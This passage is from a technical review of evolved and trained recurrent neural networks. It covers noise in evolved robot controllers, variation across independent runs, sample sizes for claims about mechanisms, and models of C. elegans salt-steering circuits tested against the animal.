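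Cliff and colleagues then switched off the network's internal noise, which had hidden the relations between the units' activities. The robot still reached the centre, and its path now showed clear phases. Away from the centre, bright input keeps unit 2 active, and unit 2 vetoes unit 12. At the centre, more of the dark wall is in the sensors' view, so unit 2 becomes inactive. Unit 12 can then become active and make the robot spin on the spot. The same switch operated with the noise on, although the robot might change its turning direction several times on the way.

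Removing the noise can also remove the mechanism. Husbands and colleagues showed this danger in *Analysing Recurrent Dynamical Networks Evolved for Robot Control*, although they did not present it as one. Many of their simulated robots had a unit that excited itself through several loops. Each loop halves the signal, so with $m$ loops and noise $n_t$ the output follows

$$O_t=k\,(O_{t-1}+n_t), \qquad k=\frac{m}{2},$$

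as long as the result is between 0 and 1. The noise averages zero, but the output cannot fall below zero, so random upward steps can accumulate. Once the output reaches 1, it stays there even under the most negative noise if $k(1-0.1)>1$, which requires at least three loops. With three loops, the chance of reaching 1 within 40 network cycles, the fewest in one movement step of the robot, is above 99.9%. In a robot with only touch sensors, such a unit kept one wheel at full speed and made the robot circle away from the walls. Without noise, a unit that starts at zero stays at zero, and the robot would lose its basic movement.

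After further evolution, the touch-only robot used noise differently. The output that controlled its right wheel varied randomly between about 0.55 and 0.79, and the wheel switched from half to full speed at 0.67. The robot therefore alternated between straight lines and circles, which together made a wider path that kept it away from the walls. Without noise, the output would settle on one side of 0.67 and the alternation would stop.

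The analysis of the centre-seeking robot also predicts that it will fail in arenas with different proportions. The brightness at which unit 2 switches off depends on how much of the view the dark wall fills, and so on the ratio of the wall's height to the arena's diameter. The robot had evolved in an arena of one size. Cliff and colleagues recognized this dependence and had begun to vary the dimensions during evolution, but reported no test of the finished controllers in other arenas.

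### Movement that creates the signal

The triangle controller needed the robot to turn, but the difference between the shapes was already present in the image. In other cases, the useful difference appears only because the agent moves. Scheier, Pfeifer and Kuniyoshi (1998) studied small wheeled robots that used proximity sensors to tell objects apart. A single proximity reading gives the distance to a surface and says little about the object's size. But a robot that circles a round object of radius $R$, keeping a gap $d$ and moving at speed $v$, turns at a rate of

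$$\omega=\frac{v}{R+d}.$$

A robot circling an object at 4 cm per second, with a gap of 2 cm, turns at 1.33 radians per second if the object's radius is 1 cm and at 0.67 if it is 4 cm. The difference between the robot's wheel speeds therefore depends on the object's size.

In *Two Examples of Active Categorisation Processes Distributed Over Time* (2009), Ferrauto, Tuci and colleagues credit Scheier and his colleagues with showing that an agent can greatly simplify a discrimination by acting to get better signals. They cite Nolfi's 2002 work as a case in which the categories emerge from the interaction between agent and environment, as they do with Beer's circle and diamond agent.

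In *Active categorical perception in an evolved anthropomorphic robotic arm*, Tuci, Massera and Nolfi (2009) describe a simulated arm that had to tell a ball from an ellipsoid by touch and signal which one it was touching. The ball had a radius of 2.5 cm, and the ellipsoid was 20% longer in one direction. The arm had seven joints and a hand with ten on/off touch sensors. A CTRNN with 22 sensory neurons, eight interneurons and 18 output neurons controlled it. Two of the outputs had no effect on movement and served only to report the category. The score required their values for the two objects not to overlap at the end of a four-second trial, but did not specify what those values should be.

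During evolution, each arm was tested with the ellipsoid in four narrow ranges of orientation. The best arm later classified it almost perfectly at all 180 orientations, one degree apart. In *On the dynamics of active categorisation of different objects shape*, Tuci, Massera and Nolfi (2009) then examined how the arm did this from a starting position where it relied only on touch.

They measured how well the touch readings separated the objects at each of the 400 time steps. For every reading from an ellipsoid trial, they found the readings from other trials at the same step that differed on the fewest of the ten sensors, then calculated how often these closest matches also came from an ellipsoid. This share rose from about 0.5, the chance level, to about 0.9 by step 200 and then stayed there, so the hand's movements had made the readings much more informative. But some identical readings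 still occurred with both objects, and since the arm almost always identified the object correctly, it must have combined readings over time.

To find out when the arm categorised the object, Tuci and colleagues replaced its touch signals in ellipsoid trials with recordings from trials with the ball. Replacing the signals for the first 300 steps or for roughly the last 80 did not reduce performance, but longer replacements from either end did. They concluded that the arm usually categorises the object between steps 250 and 350, using all the evidence up to then, and that the categorisation is irreversible afterwards.

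The timing is well supported, but the rest of the conclusion is less so. If false signals during the first 300 steps do no harm, the arm does not need the evidence from those steps, although it may normally use it. All the replacements also put ball signals into ellipsoid trials. An arm biased towards answering "ellipsoid" would be hard to mislead this way, and putting ellipsoid signals into ball trials would test for this bias. Like Fitzpatrick's shape-swapping test, the intervention shows when the decision is made, but not which neurons make it or how.

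### Recording neurons in a homing robot

In 1996 Floreano and Mondada, of the Lausanne team, evolved a controller on a physical Khepera, a wheeled robot 6 cm across with eight simple light sensors. A simulated battery lasted about 20 seconds and recharged when the robot reached the charger, a black patch of floor next to a light. The score rewarded fast movement away from walls and gave no reward for reaching the charger, but a robot with a flat battery could not add to its score. After 240 generations, the best robot roamed the arena and headed for the charger shortly before its battery ran out.

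Floreano and Mondada recorded the network's neurons while the robot moved freely. The activity of one neuron varied with the robot's position and orientation but not with the battery's charge, which invited comparison with the cells in a rat's brain that respond to location. The recording alone does not show that the neuron guides the robot home. In an arena with one light, the activity of any neuron that responds to the light will also vary with position and orientation. If this neuron responds to the light, moving the light without moving the charger should shift its pattern of activity. If the robot also relies on the neuron to find the charger, the robot should then go to the wrong place.

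The conditions under which such a network evolves may also affect its complexity. In *Noise and the Pursuit of Complexity*, Seth evolved homing for a simulated Khepera and found that high noise in the simulation led to more complex behaviour and neural dynamics. Noise could also speed up evolution, so conditions that make a controller easier to evolve may make it harder to analyse.

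## Comparisons across independent evolutionary runs

Floreano and Mondada recorded the neurons of one robot, and most analyses so far also explain a single controller. Another evolutionary run may produce a different mechanism, so such an explanation is only a hypothesis about other controllers. Testing it requires evolving and analysing many more.

### Thirty walking circuits

In the second part of *Evolution and Analysis of Model CPGs for Walking*, Beer, Chiel and Gallagher compared independently evolved central pattern generators that drive a single leg. They evolved three populations of circuits, with three, four and five neurons per circuit. Each circuit had three motor neurons, and the rest were interneurons. The weights, biases and time constants totaled 15, 24 and 35 parameters for the three sizes. They compared the ten best circuits of each size in detail.

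These circuits differed greatly in their connections and parameters. Beer, Chiel and Gallagher could find general principles only at a fairly high level of abstraction. They defined a general principle as a pattern that recurs at a particular scale of space and time, together with a quantitative theory that explains it and makes predictions.

The six listed findings vary in how widely they apply. One is about the populations, in which circuits with more interneurons walked better. Three describe how the good circuits worked: they divided into dynamical modules, a chain of these modules made up the rhythm, and each module could switch between several stable output configurations. The other two, single-neuron modules and modules whose membership changed during the cycle, were common but not universal. The weights were specific to each circuit.

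Beer, Chiel and Gallagher also enumerated the modular structures that a circuit could have. The number of structures grows quickly with the number of neurons. Suppose every neuron switches once at the start of stance and once at the start of swing. At each change, three neurons can switch all together (one way), in two steps (six ways) or one at a time (six ways), which gives 13 ways in total. Five neurons can switch in 541 ways. With two changes per cycle, three neurons have 169 possible structures and five have 292,681. Ten circuits are far too few to show which of the five-neuron structures are common, so the finding that all ten work as a chain is much better supported than any claim about the usual order of the links.

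### Degeneracy and its levels

Circuits with such different parameters can share principles because of degeneracy, which Beer, Chiel and Gallagher define as different configurations at one level producing equivalent function at the level above. They found it between parameters and neural dynamics, between neural dynamics and behaviour, and between behaviour and fitness.

Different motor patterns can move the leg identically. Its two swing effectors pull in opposite directions, so if they are equally strong, motor outputs of 0.9 and 0.5 produce the same torque as outputs of 0.6 and 0.2. Different movements can also result in the same score, since a walker that advances 10 units every 20 time steps has the same average speed as one that advances 15 units every 30.

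To identify the differences between circuits that affect the score, Beer, Chiel and Gallagher compared the evolved motor patterns with the best possible pattern for this body. For example, once the leg has stretched too far to push, the output of the backward-swing neuron has no effect on the body's speed, but when the foot lifts matters a great deal.

A claim that two runs found "the same solution" could thus refer to their parameters, their phase portraits or their behavioural strategies, and two runs can match in one of these but differ in another. The two-neuron oscillator with cross-weights of 1 and $-1$ still has one unstable equilibrium and one limit cycle if both cross-weights are scaled up by a tenth and the biases follow the center-crossing formula, so different parameters can give the same type of portrait. The perpetual crossers among the 26 robust social circuits shared a strategy,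 but only half of them had a limit cycle. The self-exciting neuron has identical parameters and phase portraits in two different bodies, but it produces walking in one and parks a cart in the other.

### Why an average circuit can fail

When successful circuits vary, a circuit built from their average parameters may not be typical of them. Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) showed this in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, using a model neuron with five voltage-dependent conductances, which set how strongly different ion currents flow. They varied the maximum conductances at random and collected the neurons that fired one spike per burst. A neuron with the average conductances of this group fired three spikes per burst.

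The two-neuron oscillator fails more completely. Suppose a run succeeds if both outputs keep rising and falling across one half. Here are two successful circuits, both with self-weights of 4.5 and time constants of 1, and their average:

| | $w_{12}$ | $w_{21}$ | $\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit A | 1 | $-1$ | $-2.75$ | $-1.75$ | Oscillates |
| Circuit B | $-1$ | 1 | $-1.75$ | $-2.75$ | Oscillates |
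| Average | 0 | 0 | $-2.25$ | $-2.25$ | Settles at an equilibrium |

Circuit B is circuit A with the neurons' roles exchanged, so they switch in the opposite order. Averaging the two circuits cancels the connections between the neurons. Each neuron then has only a self-weight of 4.5 and a bias in the middle of its bistable range, so it stays either on or off. The circuit oscillates only if the weights of these connections are at least about 0.19 in magnitude, so any mixture with between roughly 41% and 59% of circuit B has no limit cycle.

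Averaging is safe only if the set of successful parameters is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two members stays inside the set. Center-crossing networks form a convex set because their biases are linear in the weights, so every weighted average of A and B is also center-crossing. However, the subset of center-crossing networks that oscillate is not convex. Recombination during evolution can fail for a similar reason. A descendant that inherits $w_{12}=1$ from A and $w_{21}=1$ from B has two neurons that excite each other, so it cannot oscillate whatever its biases.

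### Wiring and performance

A neural controller's architecture specifies which connections exist but not how strong they are. In *Connection and coordination*, Psujek, Ames and Beer (2006) studied how architecture relates to the dynamics of evolved pattern generators. According to a summary of the paper on enfascination's personal wiki, they covered every possible architecture with up to four neurons and a representative sample of those with five.

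They stopped there because the number of possible wirings grows rapidly with each added neuron. Excluding self-connections, three neurons have six possible connections and therefore $2^6=64$ wirings. Four neurons have 4,096 wirings and five have more than a million, and testing each wiring fairly takes repeated evolutionary runs.

Performance had three plateaus, on which circuits produced single steps, coordinated steps and well-coordinated steps. Psujek and colleagues worked out necessary and sufficient conditions for reaching each. The mathematics of small networks suggests what a necessary condition might be. A single neuron with constant input cannot oscillate, so without sensory feedback a motor neuron can vary rhythmically only if it receives signals from another rhythmic neuron, and tracing those signals back must eventually lead to a loop. All three motor neurons in a three-neuron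 circuit can therefore be rhythmic only if each has an incoming connection from another, which is true of 27 of the 64 wirings.

This condition is not sufficient, since a loop of two neurons that excite each other always settles. The same wiring allows many kinds of dynamics, so selection can produce very different behaviours within one architecture, which enfascination describes as a central lesson of the survey.

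Psujek and colleagues also examined how architecture influences evolvability, or how readily evolution can improve a circuit. Evolvability complicates any comparison across runs because the most common mechanism in an ensemble may be the easiest to find without being the best or the only one possible. For example, if two wirings can support equally good walking but evolution finds good weights for one ten times as often, that wiring will dominate the successful circuits.

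### What large populations of trained networks share

Neuroscientists have studied the same question in recurrent networks trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce an error. These networks are much easier to produce in large numbers, but they differ from evolved walkers in ways that affect the comparison. The experimenter supplies the inputs and specifies the correct output, so there is no body whose movement alters the next input. Each network is trained from a single random start, whereas evolution selects among random variants. The trained networks are also usually larger, with tens or hundreds of units. Researchers compare them using automatic measures of activity or equilibria, whereas Beer, Chiel and Gallagher analysed how each circuit produced its rhythm.

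Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. They combined four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights, and trained each of the 96 combinations from 30 random starts. In one task, three inputs delivered occasional pulses of $+1$ or $-1$, and each of three outputs had to hold the value of the latest pulse on its own input. The networks stored each of the $2^3=8$ combinations of output values as a stable equilibrium, with saddles between the equilibria that routed the state from one to another.

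Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared these arrangements by turning each network into a graph, with the equilibria as nodes and the connections giving the probability of ending at one equilibrium after starting just beside another. The graphs were very similar across architectures, but the geometry of the activity differed. When they measured how well a linear transformation could align the activity of two networks, the results clustered by architecture and activation function. In a task that required adding up one of two noisy inputs, a trained network could resemble an untrained one more closely than it resembled a trained network with a different activation function.

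The shared graphs are strong evidence that networks with very different weights can have the same arrangement of equilibria. However, the comparison required every network to have the same number of equilibria, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded the networks with an unusual number. These were under 10% of the population, but they are the ones most likely to have worked differently.

### When trained networks diverge

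Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, found much more variety. In their simplest case, they trained 10,000 two-neuron continuous-time networks, each with four weights, to go from the state $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ in ten time units. Some had a stable equilibrium near the target, others had a limit cycle that passed near it, and others reached the target briefly before decaying to zero. Some of the successful weight settings formed a continuous surface, crossed by a bifurcation, while others lay in separate regions.

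A linear version shows how islands can arise. Replace the network's nonlinear function with a straight line, set both self-weights to 1 so that they cancel the leak, and let the cross-weights be $w_{12}=-\omega$ and $w_{21}=\omega$. The state then rotates:

$$x(T)=(\cos\omega T,\ \sin\omega T).$$

With $T=10$, a quarter turn anticlockwise ($\omega\approx0.157$) and three-quarters of a turn clockwise ($\omega\approx-0.471$) both end at $(0,1)$. Their average, $\omega\approx-0.157$, ends at $(0,-1)$, opposite the target.

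Turner and colleagues then trained 400 networks of 20 to 50 units on each of three tasks that involved comparing pulses or reproducing a time interval. They reduced each network's dynamics to a graph and found only a few types per task. In the interval task, the four most common types accounted for 93% of the networks. The types could be hard to tell apart in normal trials but behaved differently with longer intervals or stronger pulses. For example, one network stored the size of a pulse as a slowly changing state, and another stored it as a limit cycle. Jarne and Laje (2019), in *Graceful degradation of recurrent neural networks as a function of network size*, also found that 50-unit networks could solve the same task with different underlying dynamics.

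Turner and colleagues conjecture that the choice of task explains much of the difference from the 2019 results. The earlier tasks required an informative output throughout the trial, while theirs required one only at the end, which leaves the network freer until then. They found less variety when they tried the task with two noisy inputs themselves. They also tested their networks more severely, with inputs outside the training range.

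Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured variation at three levels in 3,400 networks, with 50 random starts per condition. They compared weights after relabelling the neurons to make each pair of networks match as closely as possible, which would remove the difference between circuits A and B above. To compare behaviour, they measured how much errors varied across networks when the trial or the delay was twice as long as in training.

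| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Training reshapes internal activity more | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

The first two rows show that the same change can make networks more alike in their dynamics and less alike in their weights, so one measure of similarity is not enough. The result for size depends on keeping the amount of internal reshaping constant as the network grows. In ordinary training, larger networks tend to rely more on their random starting activity, which can make their dynamics more varied.

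### Agreement that comes from the search

Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, show that a task of storing eight memories does not require eight equilibria, even if thousands of networks all solve it that way. They first trained a standard network, then trained another on the same task with a penalty whenever a linear transformation of its activity could predict the activity of the first. Networks trained this way still solved the task but kept the memories in continually changing activity, without stable equilibria. The same happened in two other tasks. In one of them, all 40 networks trained in the ordinary way had found the standard solution, whatever their random start and initial weight scale. Some alternatives performed better than the standard networks in difficult conditions outside the training range.

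Ordinary gradient descent tends to find one kind of solution even when several would work. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, explain this preference in a linear network that must reproduce the size of a pulse after a delay, with its output unconstrained at all other times. If the weights must be small, the best solution holds the pulse in a single persistent pattern of activity, whereas the best solutions for keeping activity small pass the pulse through a sequence of patterns and amplify it just in time for the output. These low-activity networks are the most sensitive to noise. Gradient descent from small initial weights finds a solution like the persistent one.

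Evolutionary search has different biases from gradient descent. It usually limits the range of the weights but does not reward small ones, and noise during the trials would penalize the fragile low-activity solutions. The two methods might therefore produce different typical mechanisms even on an identical task without a body, and the agreement that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found may not hold for evolved controllers.

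The evolved walkers have more in common with the networks of Turner and colleagues. The walkers are scored on the distance covered by the end of a trial, which many patterns of movement can achieve, and their parameters and modular structures vary while a few broader principles hold. Beer's circle-catching task also scores only the agent's position when the object lands, but all of Fitzpatrick's agents for that task relied on width, so a score that depends on the end of the trial does not always produce a variety of strategies. The smallest networks Huang and colleagues studied had 32 units, so it would be a guess to extend their trend with size to five neurons and expect very small networks to be especially varied.

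### How many runs are enough

A few runs can be enough to show that solutions differ. *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space* (2026) trained three networks on each of three tasks and removed couplings between their patterns of activity. The couplings that could be removed without much loss varied from one network to another. Comparing more runs can also help separate stable features from accidental ones, which analyzing a single network cannot do. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) trained networks to switch between brain-like rhythms. The neurons for the slow theta rhythm stayed largely independent of the rest in most runs, but the relations among the neurons for the faster rhythms changed from run to run.

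A claim that all successful networks share a feature needs a larger sample. If $n$ independent networks all have it, the proportion of exceptions could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

$$1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

If every network examined shares a feature, the 95% upper limit on the proportion of exceptions is 63% for three networks, 26% for ten, 10% for thirty and 3% for a hundred. A feature found in all ten of the best walking circuits of one size could therefore be missing from a quarter of comparable circuits. Pooling all thirty circuits gives a tighter limit, but only for features that should not depend on size. Both limits apply to circuits selected for high scores and are a poor guide to mediocre walkers. Gallagher's set of nearly four hundred mixed generators would bring the limit below 1%, provided they evolved independently. Networks from a single population share ancestors, so ten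 of them may provide little more evidence than one.

The same calculation applies to rare mechanisms. In Turner and colleagues' interval task, 7% of the networks fell outside the four most common types. A sample of ten networks would include none of these 48% of the time, and it would take a sample of 42 to reduce that chance below 5%.

More runs of the same kind cannot correct a bias in the search. One solution to the interval task never appeared among Turner and colleagues' 400 standard networks but was the most common in networks whose units had gates to control their memory. Studies of evolved controllers can guard against such bias by varying the parameter ranges, the initial population and the amount of noise, as well as the random starts.

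For a claim about the typical mechanism on a task, a reasonable minimum is several dozen successful runs under each of a few such conditions, with every successful run included. The analyst should identify the mechanism in some of the runs and use it to predict how the others respond to disturbances. A claim that the task requires the mechanism would also need a proof or a deliberate search for exceptions, like Qian and Pehlevan's. An evolutionary version of that search could reward controllers for both solving the task and differing from those already found.

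## Evolved nematode circuits tested against the animal

An ensemble of successful networks shows which mechanisms a search tends to find. If the networks model a living animal, researchers can also ask whether any of them works as the animal does. The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a good test case because they have mapped nearly all the connections among its 302 neurons.

The worm's wiring map contains more than 7,000 connections, but for most of them it does not show whether they excite or inhibit, or how strongly. Recording from the neurons has been difficult because the worm is tiny and its body is under pressure. Modellers can instead fix the wiring and use an evolutionary search to find the unknown strengths, scoring each simulated worm on how well it reproduces a behaviour of the real one. Because of degeneracy, separate runs produce different strengths, which gives experimenters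 a set of candidate mechanisms to choose between.

### Steering with a single sensor

Klinotaxis is the behaviour modellers have studied most closely in this way. The worm steers gradually up a chemical gradient by comparing concentrations as its head sweeps from side to side. Worms approach salt because the bacteria they eat release it. They also use klinokinesis, making sharp turns more often when the salt concentration is falling.

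A crawling worm lies on its side, so its head sweeps towards its belly (ventrally) and its back (dorsally). It senses salt at effectively one point, so it cannot compare the two sides at the same moment. Its main salt sensors are a pair of neurons called ASE. The left neuron, ASEL, responds when salt rises, and the right, ASER, when it falls. The review *Chemosensory signal transduction in Caenorhabditis elegans* (2021) cites calcium imaging and electrical recordings as evidence for this division.

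A simple model shows how a worm can steer with these signals. Suppose it crawls at speed $v$ while its head swings to either side of its average direction by an angle $A\sin\omega t$. Let $g$ be the salt gradient across its path, positive when the left side is saltier, and let $f$ be the gradient along its path. For small swings, the concentration at the head changes at the rate

$$\dot c(t)\approx v\,(f+gA\sin\omega t).$$

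Suppose also that, after a delay $\delta$, rising salt weakens the head's turning and falling salt strengthens it, both with strength $k$. The turning rate is then

$$\omega A\cos\omega t\,\big[1-k\,\dot c(t-\delta)\big],$$

and its average over a whole cycle is

$$\tfrac12\,k\,v\,g\,\omega A^2\sin\omega\delta.$$

A positive value means a gradual turn to the left, towards more salt. The gradient along the path has no net effect on the turn because it affects the swings to both sides equally. The delay is essential because salt rises fastest when the head points towards the saltier side, and the response must weaken the return swing that follows. This leaves the worm pointing towards more salt. The worm's cycle lasts about 4.2 seconds, so the best delay is about 1.05 seconds. A delay of between 2.1 and 4.2 seconds would steer the worm the wrong way.

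Izquierdo and Lockery (2010) evolved the first circuits of this kind, with one cell that responds to rising salt, one that responds to falling salt, and a dorsal and a ventral neck motor neuron. A rhythmic input drives the two motor neurons in opposite phase, and the difference between their outputs turns the head. The salt signal reaches both motor neurons, so it would largely cancel if they always responded equally. Izquierdo and Lockery analysed 77 evolved networks and found that steering depends on when each motor neuron is saturated.

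For example, suppose that both neurons have a total input plus bias of $-3$ at rest, and the rhythm adds 3 to one and subtracts 3 from the other at the peak of a swing. Their outputs are then 0.50 and 0.002. If a salt signal lowers both inputs by 0.4, the first output falls to 0.40 and the second hardly changes, so the difference shrinks by about 20%. Half a cycle later, the neurons swap roles. If both totals were zero at rest, the same signal would reduce the difference by less than 1%. Motor neurons in a center-crossing arrangement would therefore be almost useless for steering by this method. The circuit also works with a resting total of $+3$ if the salt signal has the opposite sign.

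*Neural Network-Based Autonomous Search Model with Undulatory Locomotion Inspired by Caenorhabditis Elegans* (2022) applies this principle to a klinotaxis circuit built by hand, giving two motor neurons large negative biases so that each is saturated for half of every cycle.

### From 302 neurons to ten

The 2010 circuit left out the neurons between the sensors and the motor neurons. To include them, Izquierdo and Beer searched the worm's wiring diagram, or connectome, for paths from chemical sensors to neck motor neurons (*Connecting a Connectome to Behavior*, 2013). Almost every neuron in the worm lies on such a path, so they narrowed the search in stages.

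| Paths included | Neurons remaining |
|---|---|
| From any of the main chemical sensors to any neck motor neuron | 90.7% of the worm's neurons |
| From ASE to the SMB motor neurons | 88.4% |
| The same, with at most three connections | 23 neurons |
| The same, with at least two contacts per connection | 10 neurons |

Izquierdo and Beer chose ASE because worms can still find salt after experimenters kill all the other sensory neurons of its type. They chose SMB because it sets the size of the body's side-to-side movements, which a worm could vary to steer. Three connections is the lowest limit on path length that lets every ASE neuron reach every SMB neuron. A contact is a single chemical synapse or gap junction (a direct electrical link). They assumed that pairs of neurons with more contacts interact more strongly.

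The final circuit has two ASE neurons, four SMB neurons, and two pairs of interneurons, AIY and AIZ. Earlier experiments had linked both pairs to klinotaxis. The search had not used that information, so the match gives some support to the selection. However, the last step removed 13 neurons that may matter in the animal.

The evolutionary algorithm set 20 parameters, which were the same for the dorsal and ventral sides but could differ between left and right. The simulated worm was a point moving at 0.022 cm per second. A sine wave from outside the circuit supplied the rhythm. Each trial lasted 500 seconds and started 4.5 cm from the peak of the gradient. With $d(t)$ as the distance to the peak and $T$ as the length of the trial, the score was the chemotaxis index

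$$CI=1-\frac1T\int_0^T\frac{d(t)}{d(0)}\,dt.$$

Of 100 runs, 17 produced circuits that scored below 0.5. Izquierdo and Beer analysed the 27 circuits that scored at least 0.75. That threshold is strict because a worm that crawled straight to the peak would take about 205 seconds and score only 0.80. The 27 circuits did equally well on a differently shaped gradient, similar to those used in laboratory tests.

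The score rewarded getting close to the peak and staying there by any method, and these circuits did so by klinotaxis. Their average turning was proportional to the gradient across the path and independent of the gradient along it, as in the simple model. Izquierdo and Beer note that real worms show qualitatively similar relationships, which the search had not selected for.

### The mechanism in one circuit

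Izquierdo and Beer explained one of the best circuits neuron by neuron. When salt rises, ASEL excites both AIY cells. The left cell, AIYL, responds to small changes, but the right cell, AIYR, has a strongly negative bias and responds only to large increases. Together they cover a wider range of changes than either alone.

The AIY cells then excite the AIZ cells, so the activity of AIZ rises with salt. Each AIZ cell receives a chemical synapse only from the AIY cell on its own side, yet AIZR responds to falling salt although AIYR does not. The signal crosses from AIZL through a gap junction, which pulls the two membrane potentials together. If the junction has conductance $G$ and the input to AIZL changes by $\Delta$, the two potentials eventually change by

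$$\Delta V_L=\frac{1+G}{1+2G}\,\Delta, \qquad \Delta V_R=\frac{G}{1+2G}\,\Delta.$$

For example, when $G=1$, AIZR receives a third of the change. The corresponding junction between the AIY cells has little effect on their outputs in this circuit because those outputs are saturated.

AIZL inhibits the left pair of SMB neurons, while AIZR excites the right pair. When salt rises, both effects reduce the difference between the dorsal and ventral outputs, because the sensitive range lies at opposite ends of the rhythm in the two pairs. The head therefore turns less. Falling salt activates ASER, which inhibits AIY, and the same chain of connections then makes the head turn more.

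The change in turning lasts for about one head sweep, or 2.1 seconds. In the simple model, this is the best duration for a response of constant strength, because a longer response would begin to weaken the next swing towards the saltier side. Izquierdo and Beer tested the timing by changing the salt concentration once, at different points in the cycle. The worm's path turned most when the change came as the head pointed furthest from the average direction of travel. When the change came a quarter of a cycle later, it affected parts of both turns almost equally and left the direction unchanged.

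This explanation connects the evolved parameters, through every layer of the circuit, to the worm's path. It also fits the results Izquierdo and Beer got when they altered each parameter by up to 10%. Performance declined gradually and was most sensitive to the biases and self-weights of the motor neurons and the weights from AIZ to SMB, which determine when each motor neuron can respond to salt.

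### Variation across the ensemble

The 27 circuits were most alike in their motor neurons. In all of them, rising salt reduced the difference between the dorsal and ventral outputs, and falling salt increased it. Every circuit also had at least one pair of motor neurons with self-weights below 4. These weights were too weak for bistability, so the neurons responded smoothly to salt.

The AIY cells varied much more:

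| Response to changes in salt | AIY cells (of 54) |
|---|---|
| No response | 6 |
| Responds only to rises or only to falls | 10 |
| Responds in the same direction to both | 12 |
| Responds in opposite directions to rises and falls | 26 |

The signs of the connections from ASEL and ASER explain the last two rows. If both neurons excite an AIY cell, its activity shows that salt has changed but not in which direction. In 25 of the 27 circuits, at least one AIY cell could distinguish a rise from a fall. Every AIZ cell could. In 24 circuits, the AIZ gap junction widened the cells' range more than the AIY junction did.

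Simulated ablations reflected this pattern. Removing either AIZ cell substantially impaired klinotaxis in all 27 circuits. Removing one AIY cell severely impaired it in most circuits but left it intact in others. Experimenters had killed these neurons in real worms only in pairs, and their results also varied more for AIY than for AIZ. This is weak support for the model, because the model's variation comes from different evolved parameters, whereas the variation in the animals could come from experimental error. Removing a pair from the model would not be a better comparison, because it would cut the only route from sensors to muscles.

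Izquierdo and Beer proposed five kinds of experiment to find out which of the evolved mechanisms, if any, the worm uses:

- Measure whether worms turn more sharply when heading down the gradient than when heading up it, as all the successful circuits did.
- Kill individual AIY and AIZ cells instead of pairs.
- Compare the effects of killing the left and right AIY cells, to find out whether one cell does most of the work, the two cover different ranges, or both cover the full range.
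- Record how the interneurons respond to changes in salt, to narrow down the signs of the connections.
- Block the gap junctions separately, which was not feasible in 2013.

They saw the evolved circuits as a source of hypotheses for such experiments, and the ten-neuron network as a starting point that later models should extend.

Izquierdo, Williams and Beer (2015), in *Information Flow through a Model of the C. elegans Klinotaxis Circuit*, also looked for common features of the ensemble. They disconnected the circuits from the environment, applied 2,200 changes in salt, and calculated how much each neuron's output reduced uncertainty about the change. The flow of information was consistent across the ensemble, despite the large differences in parameters. AIY combined the signals for rising and falling salt, usually with a strong difference between left and right. The gap junction made the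 two AIZ cells more alike, and the SMB neurons passed information only at some phases of the rhythm. The neck carried more information about small changes than large ones, and more about rises than falls.

However, inverting a neuron's response does not change this measure. An AIZ cell that becomes more active when salt rises can carry the same amount of information as one that becomes less active. The consistency that Izquierdo and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence about the signs of the connections, which later experiments in the worm helped to determine.

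### A larger circuit

The ten-neuron model leaves out much of the worm, and its mechanism may depend on those omissions. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Neural model generating klinotaxis behavior accompanied by a random walk*, used 12 pairs of interneurons and evolved 463 parameters. Their more realistic ASEL responds either fully or not at all to a rise in salt, and larger rises make a response more likely. Steering in response to rising salt is therefore all-or-none on each occasion but graded on average.

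Of 300 evolved models, 108 succeeded, and they steered by the same principle as the smaller circuits. The dorsal and ventral motor neurons were sensitive to salt in alternation, but this time neither the wiring nor the parameters had to be symmetrical. All 108 had motor neurons with strongly negative biases, one of the two arrangements found in 2010. These results are good evidence that the principle does not require a minimal circuit, but weaker evidence about how often evolution would find it. Chen and colleagues describe a single search with a population of 300, so the 108 successes may be related rather than independent solutions.

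Chen and colleagues compared ten of the models with ablation experiments on real worms. For these tests they let each synapse's strength drift slowly at random, which also reproduced how worms wander where there is no salt gradient. As in the animal, removing both AIZ cells was very damaging, removing both AIY cells had only a slight effect, and removing ASER did more harm than removing ASEL. The main mismatch was the pair of RIV neurons, which the models needed but the worm does not.

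They then gave the same neurons the same number of connections but placed them at random. This network also evolved klinotaxis. Success at the task is therefore not evidence that a model has the right wiring, and a model that matches the worm's connectome may still evolve the wrong signals. In the successful models, the output of AIZL usually rose with salt concentration, as in the representative circuit from 2013.

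### Recordings from the worm

Experiments have since contradicted this part of the 2013 circuit's mechanism, in which AIY excites AIZ and AIZ becomes less active when salt falls. Li and colleagues (2014) found that AIY inhibits AIZ by releasing acetylcholine, which opens a chloride channel on AIZ. In *Neuronal sensorimotor integration guiding salt concentration navigation in Caenorhabditis elegans*, Matsumoto, Toyoshima and colleagues (2024) used calcium recordings to show that the activity of AIZ rises together with that of ASER when salt falls.

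Hironaka and Sumi (2025) returned to the ten-neuron circuit after these results in *A neural network model that generates salt concentration memory-dependent chemotaxis*. They ran one set of 100 searches with no extra constraint and another in which AIY had to inhibit AIZ. The best circuits scored 0.855 without the constraint and 0.877 with it, both close to the maximum of about 0.90 for a worm that crawls straight to the peak in their 1,000-second trials. But when salt fell, AIZ became more active only in the constrained circuit, as it does in the animal. It became less active in the unconstrained circuit.

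The chemotaxis index cannot detect this error, because steering depends only on the combined effect of three connections. Suppose the motor neurons have negative biases, so that falling salt has to increase their input. Four combinations of signs achieve this:

| ASER to AIY | AIY to AIZ | AIZ to SMB | AIZ activity when salt falls |
|---|---|---|---|
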